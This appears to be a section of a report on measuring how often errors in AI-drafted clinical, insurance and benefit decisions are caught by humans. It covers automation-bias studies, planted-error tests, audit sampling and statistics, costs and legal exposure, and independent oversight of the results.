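Most experiments with deliberate errors in medicine measure how much worse clinicians do when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

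Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

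If the errors harmed performance only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. It was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A drop in accuracy doesn't translate directly into a surfacing rate, because a physician may get a case wrong for reasons unrelated to the AI. Experiments that ask people to find errors are closer to what an operator needs. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about as many omissions as factual mistakes.

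Radiologists did better in a proofreading test reported in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Twelve of them read 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. Residents caught about half, and more senior radiologists caught 69% to 94%. But proofreading was their only task, and errors were much more frequent than usual. When an AI proofreader, DeepSeek-R1, read 800 real reports from the same hospital, it found only 117 confirmed errors.

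The study also provides real numbers for the calculation at the start of this section. DeepSeek-R1 caught 84.4% of the planted errors. If it caught natural errors equally often, the 800 reports contained about 139 of them, and it missed about 22. In another test, on reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals, it caught 95% of the errors. That rate would put the total at 123, but the rate is probably too high because quality control had already found something wrong with those reports.

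People may also notice an error but not act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. But they changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they changed after seeing a correct AI rating. A test should therefore record both whether the reviewer objected and what they signed or sent.

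### Keeping planted errors away from real people

A planted error must not reach a patient, a defendant or a claimant, so invented cases are safest. For example, an insurer could take a request it settled years ago, change the names and dates, attach a wrong draft denial and put it in its physicians' queue. If the physicians miss the error, nobody loses treatment. But invented cases may be too tidy. Fox and colleagues warn that acted and simulated consultations are cleaner and more purposeful than real ones.

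If a tester has to use live cases, the organisation needs software that blocks the output until the tester has removed the planted error. Relying on the tester's memory isn't enough, because if a tester plants 200 errors a year and forgets to remove one in 1,000, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be released that year.

Some processes are unsuitable for live tests even with a block. A police report is potential evidence, and agencies in California must keep the first draft, so a false statement planted in a real draft would stay on file. A department can test officers with a staged recording instead. Chatbot users have not agreed to a test, and the operator can't take back an answer that someone has read. It is better to test volunteers who know that some answers will be wrong, although knowing this will make them more careful than ordinary users.

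### Why a flat count of complaints can hide a worse system

In the insurer example, the system wrongly denied 2,600 of 10,000 requests, and 31% of those errors surfaced. Suppose the system gets much worse the next year, while patients find it harder to appeal.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 2,600 | 3,900 |
| Surfacing rate | 31% | 20% |
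| Denials overturned on appeal | 800 | 780 |
| Wrong denials that stand | 1,800 | 3,120 |

Errors rose by half, but a dashboard that counts overturned denials would look flat, or even slightly better.

Surfacing rates can fall for many ordinary reasons, including improvements in the AI. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft documents, found that they verified about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, while those who had seen errors verified more. These correlations come from self-reports, and some respondents may skim only the passages that rarely go wrong.

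If trust does reduce checking, a more accurate tool may not reduce the share of outputs with uncaught errors. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but its users check less and catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. Then 4% of outputs still contain an uncaught error. The share in which users catch an error falls from 6% to 1%, so counting only caught errors would suggest a large improvement.

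Screen layout can have a similar effect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Moving the suggestion to the top of the page could therefore lower the surfacing rate even if the model stays the same.

Edit rates can mislead too. The hospital system NYU Langone tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians found more errors in the AI's. A hospital that tracked only edits would have concluded that the AI wrote better summaries.

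Reviewers can also fall behind. Pistillo and colleagues note that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agents' work a week. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that pace would take almost two years, so the delay between a flag and a human decision is also worth tracking.

### A monitoring routine

An operator can notice such changes with a small random audit that never stops and an occasional round of planted errors. For the insurer, the routine might look like this:

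1. Every month, a computer draws 25 unappealed denials from that month, and physicians check them against the written definition of an error.
2. Twice a year, a tester puts 100 planted errors in the queue of the staff who review denials before they go out.
3. An analyst keeps one chart of the true failure rate and another of the surfacing rate.
4. A change to the appeal rules, staffing, interface or model triggers a fresh audit of 300 files.

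Twenty-five files a month is a modest load. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians used a short survey to evaluate 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%). The insurer would check a smaller share, about 3% of its denials.

Monthly results will vary widely. If 20% of unappealed denials are wrong, an ordinary month will show anywhere from 1 to 9 errors in 25 files. Files are better drawn monthly and judged quarterly, when an ordinary quarter will show 8 to 22 errors in 75 files. If patients still appealed 1,000 denials in the bad second year, 35% of the unappealed ones would be wrong. A typical quarter would then show about 26 errors, and about four in five quarters would show more than 22.

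After a full year, the audit would have found about 104 errors in 300 files, compared with 60 the year before. The surfacing rate would be between about 18% and 23%, clearly lower than the first year's 27% to 36%. Detecting a smaller change would take far more files. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate among unappealed denials from 20% to 24%, the insurer would have to check about 1,700 files each year.

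Both charts should group errors by the date of the denial. Patients may appeal a December denial in February, so an analyst who divides this month's successful appeals by this month's errors is comparing different patients. The latest few months will always look too low, so the charts should mark them as incomplete.

Planted errors help explain a change in the charts. If more wrong denials reach patients but the staff who check denials catch as many planted errors as before, the AI has probably got worse. If the staff catch fewer, their checking has probably got worse.

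The audit itself has to stay the same, as the changing rules of the food benefit audit showed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) kept the AI reviewer and the evidence fixed in *One note in three*, their companion audit of three commercial note-writing tools, and changed only the reviewer's instructions. The share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79.0%. When an operator has to revise its definition of an error, auditors should apply the old and new versions to the same files for a while. They can also mix some of last year's files into this year's, without telling the reviewers, to see whether the reviewers have become stricter.

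*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI in their research, also suggests recording whether a person had already reviewed each audited output, how much AI helped with that review, how serious any defect was and how long it went unnoticed.

A vendor may update a model without telling its customers, and then nobody will know to order the fresh audit. Contracts should require notice of updates, and every output should be labeled with the version of the model that produced it. For planned changes, the operator can send a random half of cases through the new version for a few weeks and audit both halves.

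### Cost, privacy and legal exposure

If a physician needs 45 minutes for each file and costs $150 an hour, checking 300 files takes 225 hours and costs about $34,000 a year. An insurer with 10,000 denials a year would pay $3.40 per denial. An insurer with 10 million needs no larger a sample, so it would pay a third of a cent per denial. Small operators, such as clinics, could reduce their burden by sharing the work of writing planted errors, though each would still have to test its own staff.

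Some checks are much cheaper. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises an older study in which the fastest human proofreader took 25 seconds and cost $0.42 per radiology report. But someone who proofreads only the report can't tell whether the radiologist misread the scan.

Checking only the cases that an AI flags may save money, but ordinary reviews can find errors the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for the US food benefits that states audit every month. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met an error target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases. It fell from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews.

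Audits also need personal records that an organisation might otherwise delete. The clinic that deletes its drafts and recordings could have a computer choose one appointment in 40 in advance, keep those records until a physician has checked them, and delete the rest. That would give it 25 of its 1,000 letters to audit each month. The clinic would have to tell patients and let them refuse, and it should report how many refused alongside its results, since those patients may differ from the others.

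If 60 of 300 sampled denials were wrong, the insurer can correct those 60, but it has probably wrongly denied about 1,740 other patients and doesn't know which ones. To find more of them, it should look for a common cause among the 60. If 25 came from one misread coverage rule, physicians can review every denial under that rule.

Managers may reasonably worry that a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for the results. An audit can show that the organisation knew about a problem, and that knowledge can also trigger legal deadlines for reporting it. In the United States, attorney–client privilege can protect a company's communications with its lawyers about an audit, but not the underlying facts. A 2005 US law gives some protection to safety analyses that healthcare providers prepare for a listed patient safety organisation, but it doesn't cover the original medical records. Rules differ in other countries,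 and protection often depends on how the organisation set up the audit, so it should get legal advice before selecting the first file.

Not looking for errors has its own risks. National Highways knew about a problem with its speed cameras for months before acting, and the delay became part of the scandal. Before starting an audit, an organisation should decide who must act on the results and by when.

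### Who should hold the results

The team that runs the AI system needs the details of each error to fix it, but it shouldn't choose the sample, keep the list of planted errors or calculate the rates. Those tasks belong with someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on a low error rate, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board. The reviewers in Virginia's food benefit audit had an incentive to find cases correct because their own agency wanted a low error rate.

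Managers will also want to know how each reviewer scored on the planted errors. Airports use such scores to decide who needs retraining. But a reviewer can catch every error by objecting to everything, so managers should look at false alarms as well. They also need enough tests per person, because the difference between catching 4 of 10 planted errors and catching 6 could be chance.

Outsiders also have to be able to check the figures. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that independent assessors or government staff examine what AI companies report about their own oversight. They point out that most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the public version of the most extensive independent assessment so far. A regulator could avoid depending on a redacted version by drawing the sample itself and having its own reviewers recheck part of it.
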